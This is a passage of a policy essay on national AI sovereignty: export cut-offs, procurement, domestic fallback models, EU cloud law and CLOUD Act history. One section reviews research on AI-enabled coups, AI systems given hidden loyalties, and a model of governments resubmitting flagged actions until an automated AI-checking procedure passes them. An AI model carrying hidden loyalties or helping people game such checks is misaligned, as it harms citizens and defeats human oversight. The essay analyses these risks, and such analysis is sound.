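|---|---|---|
| Prices rise or the service gets worse | A predatory software company | Contracts and software that allow a change of model |
| The provider limits supply, to raise prices or to use its chips for something else | OPEC, the oil exporters' group | Suppliers in several countries, and some computing at home |
| The supply stops altogether | Russia | Secure domestic data centres for national security work, and a weaker model from a close ally as a fallback |

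A state that confuses the risk of an export ban with the risk of a price rise will waste money. Switching from Claude to GPT would not help against an American export ban, and building a complete national system to avoid a price rise would cost far more than paying the higher price.

Tanner and colleagues suggest that a government decide where to spend by asking, for each layer, whether a failure there would disrupt everything else, whether policy could improve its position in about three to five years, whether alternative suppliers exist, and whether it can reduce the risk while staying dependent. For advanced chips, the answers favour spreading orders and keeping reserves, since a shortage would hurt every user and few governments could build a factory in time. They think most countries have their best chance of real control in applications, such as Assist.

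Ito (2026) wrote *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US* in June, after an American order had led Anthropic to suspend its newest models. He concluded that governments should use many models and be able to switch between them, because a threat to withdraw one would then be much weaker. He calls this a form of deterrence. He also wants countries to test models themselves and combine them with national data, so that they can interpret their own defence intelligence and health statistics without relying on outsiders.

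The recommendations can conflict. A provider that reserves capacity at a fixed price will want a commitment in return, and a state that has committed most of its budget to one provider has less to spend on the alternatives Ito recommends. Data centre deals carry a similar danger. Leicht notes that a developer may prefer to fill a foreign data centre with its own chips, which would lock the host in by making it too expensive to leave.

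By June, Leicht most emphasised securing a valued place in the supply chain. American companies would build the models, while Europe, Japan and South Korea would supply the advanced manufacturing, components and data centres those companies needed. Chatham House, the London think tank, similarly advises countries to pick one or two specialities and trade them for guaranteed long-term access. A ministry could add a second model in months, but building an industry that American companies depend on takes years, and many buying states will never have one.

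Supporters of buying abroad also disagree about whom to buy from. Leicht wants America to remain the main partner. Chatham House thinks many middle powers would do best to align deliberately with either the US or China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, published after the June suspension, favours preserving a choice between them.

### What the argument assumes

All these plans depend on providers competing for a government's business. Leicht himself made the best case that they may not, in *Cut Off* (Leicht 2026), a month before the suspension. Microsoft can sell another copy of Office at almost no cost, but each additional user of a frontier model uses chips that the provider could use for someone else. When chips are short, he argues, a government's willingness to buy does little to secure it access. Providers may also hold back a model because it is dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic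 offered Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, only to a small group of mostly American companies, and OpenAI then restricted a similar model.

He proposes that a state offer something the provider lacks, such as cheap electricity for a data centre, in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. If the company broke its promise, the host could cut off the power and leave the company with an expensive, idle building. If Washington ordered the company to break its promise, American firms with money at stake would lobby against the order. The deal suits states with spare electricity, but it depends on the host being willing to shut down a data centre that its own economy may be using. Poorer states could use the institute's alternative, which is to buy as a bloc. But joint buying doesn't produce more chips, so it would help more with price than with a shortage.

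Ito expects rivals to match any leading model within months. If he is right, a buyer refused the newest model would soon find something comparable. Most paperwork could wait that long, but a security agency might not be able to if attackers already had the better model.

Competition also helps only buyers that can tell good models from bad ones and switch between them. Governments that buy finished products may lose the staff who could do this, since engineers have little reason to stay in a department that only manages licences. Gina Neff, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, described the institute's message to Lighthouse Reports as "let's outsource to our buddies" rather than an argument for building such capacity inside the National Health Service.

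The institute's 2026 paper does argue for public capacity. It recommends technical careers in government with competitive pay, and contracts that oblige suppliers to use open interfaces and let customers take their data and models elsewhere. Such contract terms would help protect customers from lock-in to any supplier, including Oracle. The institute also suggests that suppliers lend engineers and train officials, which would pass on useful knowledge but might leave those officials most comfortable with that supplier's products.

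Ito looks to AI safety institutes and national cyber-security agencies for independent judgement. Britain already has the AI Security Institute, but testing whether a model can help an attacker is a different job from checking whether it leaves vital facts out of asylum interviews. Departments would need people who understand both the technology and the department's casework.

The suspension in June put the most pressure on the assumption that access will be reliable. *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council's response, warns against downplaying the suspension and traces it to trends that had been building for some time. The council wants Europe to prioritize mastering its digital dependencies.

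The institute's non-interruption clauses give limited protection here. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* advises lawyers to look again at clauses on suspension, export controls and *force majeure* (events outside a party's control that can excuse it from delivering). Tanner and colleagues had already acknowledged in their table of remedies that contractual safeguards have limits "under geopolitical stress".

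One reply is that governments can negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts, as a paper from the University of Surrey recommends. A later administration might still break such a guarantee, but doing so would damage relations with an ally as well as a company's sales. Ito replies that maintaining access is in the United States' own interest, because the country is safer when its allies are technologically strong and its AI companies benefit from those allies' talent, infrastructure and markets.

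In February Leicht called a complete cut-off a "nuclear option", because it would ruin America's credibility as a supplier and its companies' business abroad. That makes a long, deliberate cut-off of allies unlikely, but it protects them less against a short one that officials impose hastily on security grounds.

After the suspension he told Reed that every strategy except building a frontier model was a bet. A country might bet that weaker models will stay close behind the best ones, or that most of the profit will go to those who use AI rather than those who make it. He thought a country that spread its bets would probably be fine. A country that wanted certainty would have to help build its own frontier model, and he doubted any government would pay what that would cost.

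## The case for models that no foreign power can switch off

A state can be sure of having some AI without building a frontier model. In a House of Commons debate on 10 March 2026, the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley suggested defining sovereign technology as "something that a foreign power could not switch off" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He cited what he said had happened to Microsoft systems at the International Criminal Court.

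Chi Onwurah, who had called the debate, agreed that control matters but did not endorse his wording. She criticised the Commons Library's briefing for MPs for defining sovereignty by an organisation's capacity to make "intelligent, informed choices" about its digital future. By that standard, she said, choosing between Amazon and Microsoft for a data centre would count as sovereignty.

### Applying the test

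Officials can apply Wrigley's test to a particular system, which would be hard with the Library's definition. The test depends on who can stop a running system, much more than on the nationality of its makers. Assist fails it twice, because both Anthropic and Amazon are subject to American law. A British-made model would also fail if departments could reach it only through Amazon. But an American open-weight model would pass if a department had already downloaded it to its own machines.

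Those machines would almost certainly contain American-designed chips made in Taiwan, and the US government could block new deliveries. Chips already installed normally keep working, though, so a department would have some years to find replacements. If it relied on a model running on someone else's servers, it would lose the model the same day access was cut off. The danger grows if the US also restricts software. Onwurah told MPs that the US could put British companies on its "entity list", a register of foreign organisations that American suppliers need permission to deal with, and so cut them off from cloud services and AI tools as well as chips.

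The government is trying to reduce this reliance too. In June 2026 it put £1.1 billion into the chip industry (Computer Weekly, *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*, 2026). In November it invested in Fractile, a company in Bristol and London developing AI chips (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). Britain has no factory that can make the most advanced chips, so a successful British design would probably still depend on a foreign manufacturer.

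A domestic model is easiest to justify as a fallback. If a benefits office loses access to Claude but has a domestic model that is a year behind, and has already tried it on real casework, its staff will work more slowly in the first week but will not build up a serious backlog. Anyone who cut the office off would also gain less by it, as Emerson's rule implies.

Controlling a model also makes it easier to check what it does. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, argues that governments cannot properly assess welfare or healthcare systems for bias without access to the model's weights and training data. It adds that hospitals and councils now get such access only if the vendor agrees. A department with its own copy of the weights could run any test it liked, but it would still need the maker's help to learn what the model was trained on.

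### The committee's report of July 2026

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026) came out on 7 July, soon after the American restrictions on Anthropic's newest models. On sovereignty, Onwurah's committee mainly criticised the British policy of relying on leverage. Under this policy, Britain does not need to own every layer of a technology as long as it has something its partners want, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. In March Onwurah had given the example that if Britain led the world in protein folding, an American company might be less inclined to switch off a chatbot when Britain sided with Denmark over Greenland.

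The committee thought the American restrictions had exposed the weakness of this policy. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) quotes its warning that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies". Researchers from the school had told MPs much the same that week. Onwurah then told the Commons that the restrictions proved "there is actually a kill switch", according to Beyond the Vote's record of her statement, *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026).

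By then the US government had already lifted the controls, as *Anthropic lifts export curbs as AI sovereignty fears grow* (Tarre, 2026) reported on 3 July. The episode is therefore good evidence that Washington can cut off allies, but it gives little reason to expect a long cutoff. A short interruption is enough to justify a cheap fallback, but it is a much weaker reason to spend tens of billions on a rival to Claude.

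The committee recommended that ministers define technology sovereignty and explain how they will balance domestic capability, dependence on trusted partners and wider allied networks. It wanted them to identify Britain's dependencies and use these to guide investment and procurement. The last Conservative government had sorted critical technologies into those Britain should own, those it should develop with others and those it only needed access to. The committee found this a useful start but too general to guide decisions.

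Keir Starmer, the outgoing prime minister, had refused to publish a list of technologies needing British investment because it would mean "telegraphing our specific vulnerabilities to hostile actors", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). The committee replied that Russia and China would learn little from a list, while secrecy was "leaving UK tech companies in the dark", a phrase quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty*. The committee suggested that ministers could, if necessary, share the information in confidence with Parliament's intelligence and security committee. That would address Starmer's worry, but companies would learn the government's priorities only if they could work them out from what it bought.

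The report's evidence on AI is thinner than the headlines suggested. The inquiry began in April 2025 and concentrated on health, quantum technology and space. The committee could show that Britain lacked a strategy, but it did not set out to compare ways of getting a sovereign AI model.

The government does not appear to have published a formal response by early December. In October, its own advisers on the Council for Science and Technology were still asking for an AI sovereignty plan. Daws (2026) reported in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* that they warned Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer". Ministers had announced funding before saying what it was meant to achieve.

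### Europe's proposed law

The European Commission has gone further than Britain towards turning this view into law. On 3 June 2026 it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act as part of its European Technological Sovereignty Package. According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), the Commission had identified two problems: the EU has too little computing capacity, and it depends on non-EU companies for cloud and AI computing services. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both approve the Act, which was still going through the legislative process on 18 November.

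The proposal would sort cloud services into four tiers of sovereignty. American companies could not meet the standards for sensitive government work because the CLOUD Act applies to them, according to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026). The Commission would also gain emergency powers to override chipmakers' contracts. These powers might let it redirect chips made in Europe, but they would not let it make a factory in Taiwan produce more.

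The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, calls the Act discriminatory and warns that it could split the market (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). The charge of discrimination is partly fair. If eligibility depends on which government can give a company orders, an American company will be ineligible however good its security is. The Act's supporters would answer that a foreign government's power to give those orders is the risk they want to remove. How much business American companies would lose depends largely on how much public work ends up in the strictest tiers. A rule that covered only defence and intelligence would exclude them from far less business than one that covered every town hall.

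Members of the European Parliament want the Act both to increase control over essential technologies and to help European companies grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). These aims can lead to different purchases. A government interested only in security would accept any cloud that passed the switch-off test, while one that also wanted to build an industry would be tempted to buy European even for uses that weren't sensitive.

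A European cloud would also need a model to run on it. Mistral or any developer that publishes open weights could supply one, but training a frontier model in Europe would take far more computing power. In 2025 the Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for four or five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Five of them would hold about 500,000 chips, a sixth of what Leicht estimates a competitive model would need.

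### A British frontier model

Britain's most ambitious project comes from Cosine, a start-up barely three years old. In June 2026 it announced Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that BT, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest, BAE Systems and several other large companies each signed a memorandum of understanding to help shape it. The signatures show that banks and defence companies worry about relying on American AI, but not that any of them will buy the model.

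Cosine plans to train Lumen on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. Leicht's estimate was for more than 500 times as many chips, of a newer kind. Lumen is unlikely to match the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic unless Cosine gets much more computing power or starts from a model that someone else has trained. Lumen could still be useful to a bank that wants a dependable system for its own documents.

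Starmer pledged £400 million for sovereign computing on the day Cosine announced its plans. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* had already promised up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030. In September, British technology bosses asked Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, for more than £20 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure, according to *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026). Even that would be roughly a twentieth of Leicht's $500 billion estimate. Some of those bosses would presumably compete for the contracts.

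Model size may matter less in future. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) reports that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security expect breakthroughs to come from combinations of techniques and specialised models rather than from scale alone. They may be right, but OpenAI and Google can use the same techniques and have more chips to try them on. The argument is stronger for narrow tasks. A small model trained on British benefits law might check benefits claims better than a much larger general model, and a government department could afford to run it.

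### The state as an anchor customer

An anchor customer places an early order large enough for a young company to plan around, and other buyers and investors take it as a sign that the product works. Onwurah's committee wants the government to be this kind of customer. She told the Commons that "nothing is so valuable to a company" as a signed government contract. Britain produces plenty of AI research, but its companies often look abroad for the money to grow. Onwurah particularly regretted the loss of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought.

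In August 2026 ministers announced a £100 million competition for British AI start-ups to work on public services (HM Treasury, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026). The first two contracts under a £180 million procurement programme followed on 2 December (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). Arondite will get £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap AI models without replacing the systems around them. Doubleword will get £2 million to give government access to open-weight models on British infrastructure for 18 months, and aims to halve the cost of running them.

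Neither company has to train a frontier model, but both contracts would make it easier for the state to keep working if an American provider withdrew. Together they cost less than the maximum value of the Ministry of Justice's ChatGPT contract, which makes them a cheap way to get closer to passing Wrigley's test. They are also very small for anchor contracts, at under 3% of the programme's budget.

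The procurement programme is part of Sovereign AI, a government body that also invests in start-ups. The UK Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million and typically invests £1 million to £10 million in a company, along with time on public supercomputers. If the fund owns part of a company, officials have a reason to want departments to buy its product, even when a foreign one is better. In the March debate, the Labour MP Allison Gardner asked for transparency about who would receive the money and for audits of the results. Awarding many small contracts by competition carries less of this risk than committing a large sum to one national champion.

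A successful company may not stay British either. Firms in the procurement programme keep the intellectual property they create, which helps them raise money but also makes them attractive to foreign buyers. Onwurah wants the government to consider sovereignty when it sets merger policy, so that important companies cannot leave easily.

The October 2026 Budget shows that Britain is still far from doing without American models. Ministers gave the fund another £60 million, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas", according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package included a laboratory for biological threats that will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Scientists looking for a dangerous pathogen have good reason to want the best models,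 but the credits could be worth more than the whole £180 million programme for British suppliers.

### Sharing the cost among middle powers

Several MPs in the March debate thought Britain should build with other countries. Anneliese Dodds argued that a smaller country would struggle to match the investment alone, and Gordon McKee wanted Europe, "with the UK at its heart", to compete with the United States and China. If ten countries split Leicht's $500 billion equally over four years, each would pay $12.5 billion a year, which is more than Britain has promised in total for public computing up to 2030.

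Partners would also have to agree on who controlled the joint model. If the only copy ran in France, Britain would depend on France not to switch it off, as it now depends on the United States. Each country could avoid this by keeping its own copy of the weights and enough computers to run it, although new versions would still depend on the partnership lasting. Onwurah fears that the EU's proposed Act may exclude British companies, which could make such a partnership harder.

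Some governments have settled for less than a frontier model. In 2025 about 20 European universities, companies and computing centres began OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open models for Europe's languages, with a budget of about €37 million. The same year two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, whose weights and training methods are public. If a government runs such a model on its own computers, no foreign power can switch it off. This costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much as Leicht's frontier project, but the model is much weaker.

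To be ready for a cut-off, departments would need to try the model on their own work first. ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), another Cambridge proposal, recommends that Britain link the development of open models to public computing and to adoption by institutions. It also recommends that partnerships with companies include joint development and knowledge sharing, so that British staff learn to build and adapt the systems they use.

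## The case that concentrated power is the main danger

Some writers care less about which country supplies a state's AI than about how few people control it. A British model on British computers would protect the government if Washington ordered American providers to cut off its access, but it would not protect a benefits claimant whom that government had decided to treat unlawfully, and might make the unlawful treatment easier.

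Those who see concentrated power as the main danger fear that a tiny number of people could end up controlling AI able to do most human work. They accept that power is still fairly widely spread. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%, according to *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours.

### Officials who can refuse

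Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar gave the best-known version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought. They start from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A would-be ruler needs soldiers to control the streets and officials to issue decrees, move money and keep records, and any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, several commanders refused orders, which probably prevented a greater catastrophe, according to Forethought's later article *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*.

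Davidson and colleagues then suppose that AI becomes good enough to do these people's work. A leader could replace them with systems that follow instructions, so a plan that once needed thousands of willing participants would need only a handful. Exclusive access to the best systems adds to the danger, because courts, opposition parties and loyal army units would have nothing comparable to resist with. Such access could arise without a plot, since company bosses or officials "could demand exclusive access to cutting-edge capabilities on security or productivity grounds", according to a line from the report quoted in the forum post *the coup that arrived early*. Davidson and colleagues also warn that someone could build AI systems with a hidden loyalty to themselves.

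The argument applies to systems that can run a payments office or a military unit with little human help, not to Assist, which nobody could use to stage a coup. It gets stronger as governments hand over whole jobs to AI rather than first drafts.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) relies on less advanced AI. He told the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith that AI could massively increase a US president's control over the executive branch, and that he had in mind the AI of the next three to five years, not superintelligence. He thinks the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional" (quoted in a response by DiNapoli, 2026). A president cannot personally supervise some two million civilian employees, but software that read every file and drafted every instruction could do much of the supervising.

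Most of this carries over to a state that rents its models from abroad. Replacing officials with software removes people who could refuse an order, wherever the software comes from. If a British minister wanted to stop benefit payments in towns that had voted for the opposition, many staff would have to go along with it today, and one of them would very likely call a newspaper. If a model processed the claims, the minister might need the cooperation of only the few people who write its standing instructions. A British prime minister also usually commands a majority in Parliament, so practical limits such as the need for staff cooperation may matter even more in Britain than in the United States.

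Davidson and colleagues mainly had in mind countries where the leaders who might seize power and the companies that make the AI are in the same place. Anthropic commands no soldiers or police in Britain. An American company that wanted something from the British government would be far more likely to hint at withdrawing its service than to take over a ministry. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their own most advanced models, describes a milder route to concentrated power that better fits countries that buy their AI from abroad. Governments come to depend on advanced AI for critical operations, and political power shifts towards the companies that control it without anyone having planned this.

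Exclusive access also works differently across a border. Within a country, it puts one faction ahead of its fellow citizens, but in a state that buys its AI from abroad, everyone may be behind. Forethought reports that under a recent executive order, parts of the US government will get frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. *the coup that arrived early* raises a similar concern about Project Glasswing, the mostly American group that got Mythos. The post accepts that the intentions appear genuine. A general release would also have helped attackers. A month's delay is much less serious than a coup, but during it British officials would know less than their American counterparts about what the newest models can do, and would have weaker tools for finding out.

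### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that citizens could also lose influence over their state without anyone plotting against them. According to the paper, governments and companies serve people as well as they do partly because of elections and consumer choice. Governments also need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and do the paperwork, and people who are treated badly enough strike, emigrate or stop cooperating.

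Kulveit and colleagues then suppose that AI can do this work better and more cheaply. A ministry or company that keeps people in every decision will fall behind rivals that don't, so even reluctant ones will hand decisions to AI. A state that can fund itself from AI profits instead of taxes on wages has less reason to care whether its citizens are content. AI also gives it better tools for influencing what they think, which makes it harder for them to organise and object. Changes in the economy, culture and politics reinforce each other. For example, companies that grew rich by replacing workers can lobby for rules that let them replace more. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become permanent and might even lead to human extinction.

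*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, summarises the political outcome as an effective, AI-governed state that lacks "mechanisms of democratic participation". It also says these accounts all assume that AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stopped at very good drafting assistants, states would still need their staff.

A state that buys its AI from abroad would face the same competitive pressure. A planning office flooded with AI-written objections would adopt AI to keep up, no matter who made the AI. The argument about money is harder to apply to a buying state. A country with a large AI industry could tax its profits and need less from its workers, as some oil-exporting states do. A buying state is more like an oil importer, because the profits would go mainly to California. If AI pushed British wages down, the Treasury would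 collect less income tax while paying more for AI licences. The government would still need its taxpayers, and so have a reason to keep them content, but it would have less to spend on them. It might also start to worry more about the goodwill of a few companies, or of Washington, than about that of its voters. Kulveit and colleagues don't establish which of these pressures would be stronger.

Davidson replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he described as rough notes. He agrees that states will have less incentive to look after citizens whose labour has no economic value, but he thinks a few owners, executives and officials would then gain power, rather than everyone losing it. Shareholders would still receive the income that AI generates, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned for themselves. He can't see why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states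 and companies would compete so hard that they lost control too, especially if they had truthful AI to warn them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite developers having solved technical alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also expects people to have time to respond to gradual problems, which they might not have in a coup.

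This is a good answer to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but it shouldn't much reassure a country that buys its AI from abroad. The dominant countries Davidson has in mind are the United States and China. Voters and ministers in Britain or Chile could lose most of their influence while the few dozen people he describes kept theirs. His hope that governments can respond in time also depends on how easily they can reverse what they have done, and a benefits office that has let its experienced caseworkers go cannot replace them in a month.

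### Public money and private control

Civil-liberties groups also worry about who controls public services, but they assume much less about future AI. *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, published in May 2026 by the London-based campaign group Privacy International, compares government spending on AI with earlier support for oil, coal and tobacco. The group argues that governments often backed those industries in ways that harmed their own citizens. It says the United States, and increasingly Britain, now treat AI companies more as suppliers and business partners than as firms to regulate. Its examples include the Pentagon's $200 million contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the British memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic.

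The group also reports that DSIT's representatives call their dealings with suppliers "collaborations" rather than "procurement" because they intend to develop the tools further instead of using them off the shelf. The term may be accurate, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a company is helping the government and when it is selling to it.

Privacy International also complains that the public cannot see how these systems store and process people's data, whether governments build the tools themselves or buy them. Knowing that a model is British does not help a claimant find out why it marked her case as suspicious.

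The comparison with oil is loose because much of the money on the group's list is for infrastructure, and the Ministry of Justice is a small customer of OpenAI rather than a sponsor. But the argument depends only on the modest premise that a government regulates companies less strictly when it relies on them. The complaint about secrecy is also well founded in at least one case, the ministry's redacted data agreement.

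### Would rival providers keep each other in check?

One reply is that no single company is in control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for the same customers, so a provider that overcharged a ministry or made political demands of it would risk losing the business, to the extent that the ministry could switch.

Competition does much less to stop a government from abusing its own citizens. A minister who wants to refuse claims unlawfully is better off with three providers to choose from, because he can drop any that objects. Competition among American companies also does not reduce the US government's leverage.

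More widely available AI may be harder to monitor and govern. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats neither concentrated nor widespread access as automatically safe. It also reasonably requires anyone who predicts disaster from concentration to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. In Britain those means include the courts, Parliament, auditors and the press. Davidson and colleagues explain well how one check, the reluctant official, could disappear, but they would need a further argument to show that judges and journalists could not make up for the loss.

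Hadshar favours a kind of rivalry within government that would help with this. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she was enthusiastic about giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. A parliamentary committee could then look for patterns in thousands of a ministry's decisions, using a model as good as the ministry's own. But if the committee and the ministry rented that model from the same company, a single cut-off would leave both without it.

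### Can the model refuse instead?

AI companies could also try to make their models refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. Anthropic accepts much of Davidson and colleagues' reasoning. In its published constitution for Claude, the company says it wants the model to act as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have always needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. The company absolutely prohibits Claude from helping in the most severe and flagrant cases. It leaves most others to the model's judgement, asking it to consider fair process, accountability and openness.

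Training the model to refuse matters because the company often can't see what its customers are doing. Forethought points out that government contracts often require providers to keep no data. The arrangement that prevents Anthropic from seeing officials' text in Assist has the same drawback, because the company would not notice if a ministry misused the tool.

A model that handles benefit claims one at a time may also miss a political pattern in the refusals, because each one may look routine and only someone who could compare towns would see the pattern. A human caseworker might hear about it from a colleague. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude often has limited context. Authority is also an awkward question, because a Californian company would be using its own idea of legitimacy to decide which instructions from an elected British government its software carried out.

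### The person who signs

In *The Chancellor Trap*, the political scientist Xuechen Niu (2026) argues that a person who keeps the right to make the final decision may still lose much of the ability to judge. This would weaken the reply governments can make, that a human still decides. Niu draws on imperial China, where emperors had the final say but could not read every report from a vast territory.

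After the An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors used palace eunuchs as messengers to send military orders faster than the regular bureaucracy could. Over time the eunuchs gained the authority to put some reports ahead of others, so they could influence which problems the emperor regarded as urgent, sometimes without falsifying anything. Eventually their office became more powerful than the chancellor's, although the emperor's formal authority had not changed.

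Niu sees the same danger in software that searches the files, ranks the results and drafts the recommendation. An official can approve a polished draft in a minute, but may need an afternoon to check it against the original records. With a hundred cases waiting, it makes sense for her to approve almost every draft unchecked. Her signature then shows that she saw the recommendation, but is little evidence of whether she would have reached it herself.

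Niu also compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for growth in their AI industries. Niu suggests that efficient governments may deal with failures internally, without the public hearing of them. But they may also have fewer failures, and counts of public incidents are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The historical and practical parts of the argument are more persuasive than this comparison.

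Niu proposes putting some friction back, in a form that auditors can check. For instance, an asylum caseworker might have to open the interview transcript and note the passage she relied on before the system accepted a refusal. This would reduce the time savings that the government bought the software for.

### A national model in the wrong hands

None of these dangers goes away if the state owns the AI model, and some may get worse. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a well-run system could help a later government abuse its power.

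His model has three stages. Safeguards such as laws and appeal rights come first. Public bodies then adopt AI under pressure to become more efficient. Because the AI's output is unpredictable, they add a standard procedure for checking whether each proposed action follows the rules. Finally, a new government inherits all of this. It is autocratic with probability *δ* and democratic otherwise.

Peterson divides everything a government might do, *A*, into clearly permissible actions *P*, clearly impermissible actions *I*, and contested actions *U*:

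*A* = *P* ⊔ *U* ⊔ *I*.

The symbol ⊔ means that every action belongs to exactly one of the three groups. The checking procedure, *R*, gives each action *a* one of two results:

*R*(*a*) ∈ {Pass, Flag}.

A flagged action is delayed, revised or blocked. Since the law doesn't settle the contested cases, the procedure has to decide them, and it does so consistently. An autocratic government can therefore resubmit a flagged decision with new justifications until it passes, and officials learn more with each attempt about what the procedure allows. It is harder to learn what a traditional bureaucracy will allow, because one official may object to what another accepts, and someone may leak the repeated attempts.

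In Peterson's model, clear rules and good records help deter blatant violations. Once they have done so, making the system still more uniform and auditable can increase the danger, because insiders can exploit it more easily. A later democratic government may also struggle to unwind the system enough to make it safe again. The model is theoretical, so it shows how such abuse could happen, not how likely it is. Peterson wants governments to consider what a hostile successor could do with each safeguard they build, not to abandon audits.

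The argument is the same whether the AI comes from San Francisco or Bristol. Ownership matters more if someone tries to intervene. A government with its own copy of the weights could train out any tendency to refuse, and no outside company could suspend the service, as a foreign provider could. But the foreign provider's ability to withdraw is weak protection for citizens, because it may not see how the AI is used, may want to keep the contract, or may come under pressure from its own government. Domestic ownership also has an advantage, since British courts and MPs can demand records much more easily from a public body in London than from a company in California.

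There is also a democratic case for giving ministers more control, because officials who can stall an unlawful order can also stall a lawful policy that voters chose. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter write about the United States, which has always relied partly on checks inside government, in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026). They say that an executive branch strengthened by AI is not inherently a problem, and that reasonable people disagree about how far bureaucratic friction is a proper check.

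AI could make some abuses easier to catch. Forethought notes that AI systems automatically create records, which other systems can search for suspicious behaviour, whereas a conversation between two officials may leave no trace. It recommends that governments log their use of AI comprehensively, and suggests requiring several people to authorise the most dangerous military uses. A state that ran its own model could open those logs to auditors and a parliamentary committee without a supplier's permission, though ministers would have to agree to that scrutiny or Parliament would have to impose it.

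## What dependence on foreign cloud services has shown

Governments rented email, storage and computing power from American companies for years before they rented AI models. In 2013 Britain adopted a policy of considering the public cloud first. Twelve years later about 60% of its public sector IT systems ran on cloud services, according to the official blog post *Government's Cloud First policy is 12* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud business. Their public sector customers have already had to find out whether a foreign government can obtain their data, whether a supplier will stop serving them under political pressure, and how hard it is to leave a supplier.

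### American orders for data held abroad

The CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over emails stored in Ireland. In 2013 American investigators in a drugs case obtained a warrant for a customer's messages, which Microsoft kept in a Dublin data centre. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that the warrant had no force outside the United States, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress passed the Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule. It requires cloud companies subject to American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

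American officials still need a legal order, which for the contents of messages is normally a warrant from a judge who finds probable cause that they contain evidence of a crime. The company can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order. The Act gives it a specific right to do so if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and compliance might break the law of a country that has an agreement with Washington under the Act. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and also lets British investigators demand evidence directly from American companies.

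The data a company can be forced to hand over depends on what it holds. If a department encrypts its files and keeps the only key, Amazon can hand over nothing but scrambled text.

US intelligence agencies have separate powers under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant for each target. This law, rather than the CLOUD Act, was central to Schrems II, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in July 2020. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had complained that Facebook's Irish company was sending his data to the United States, where the agencies could access it.

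The court struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement that more than 5,000 American companies used to receive personal data from Europe. It found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no independent tribunal to complain to. Many companies relied instead on standard contract clauses, in which the recipient promises to protect the data. The court allowed these clauses but required anyone sending data to check whether the law in the destination country lets the recipient keep its promises, and to stop sending data if it doesn't.

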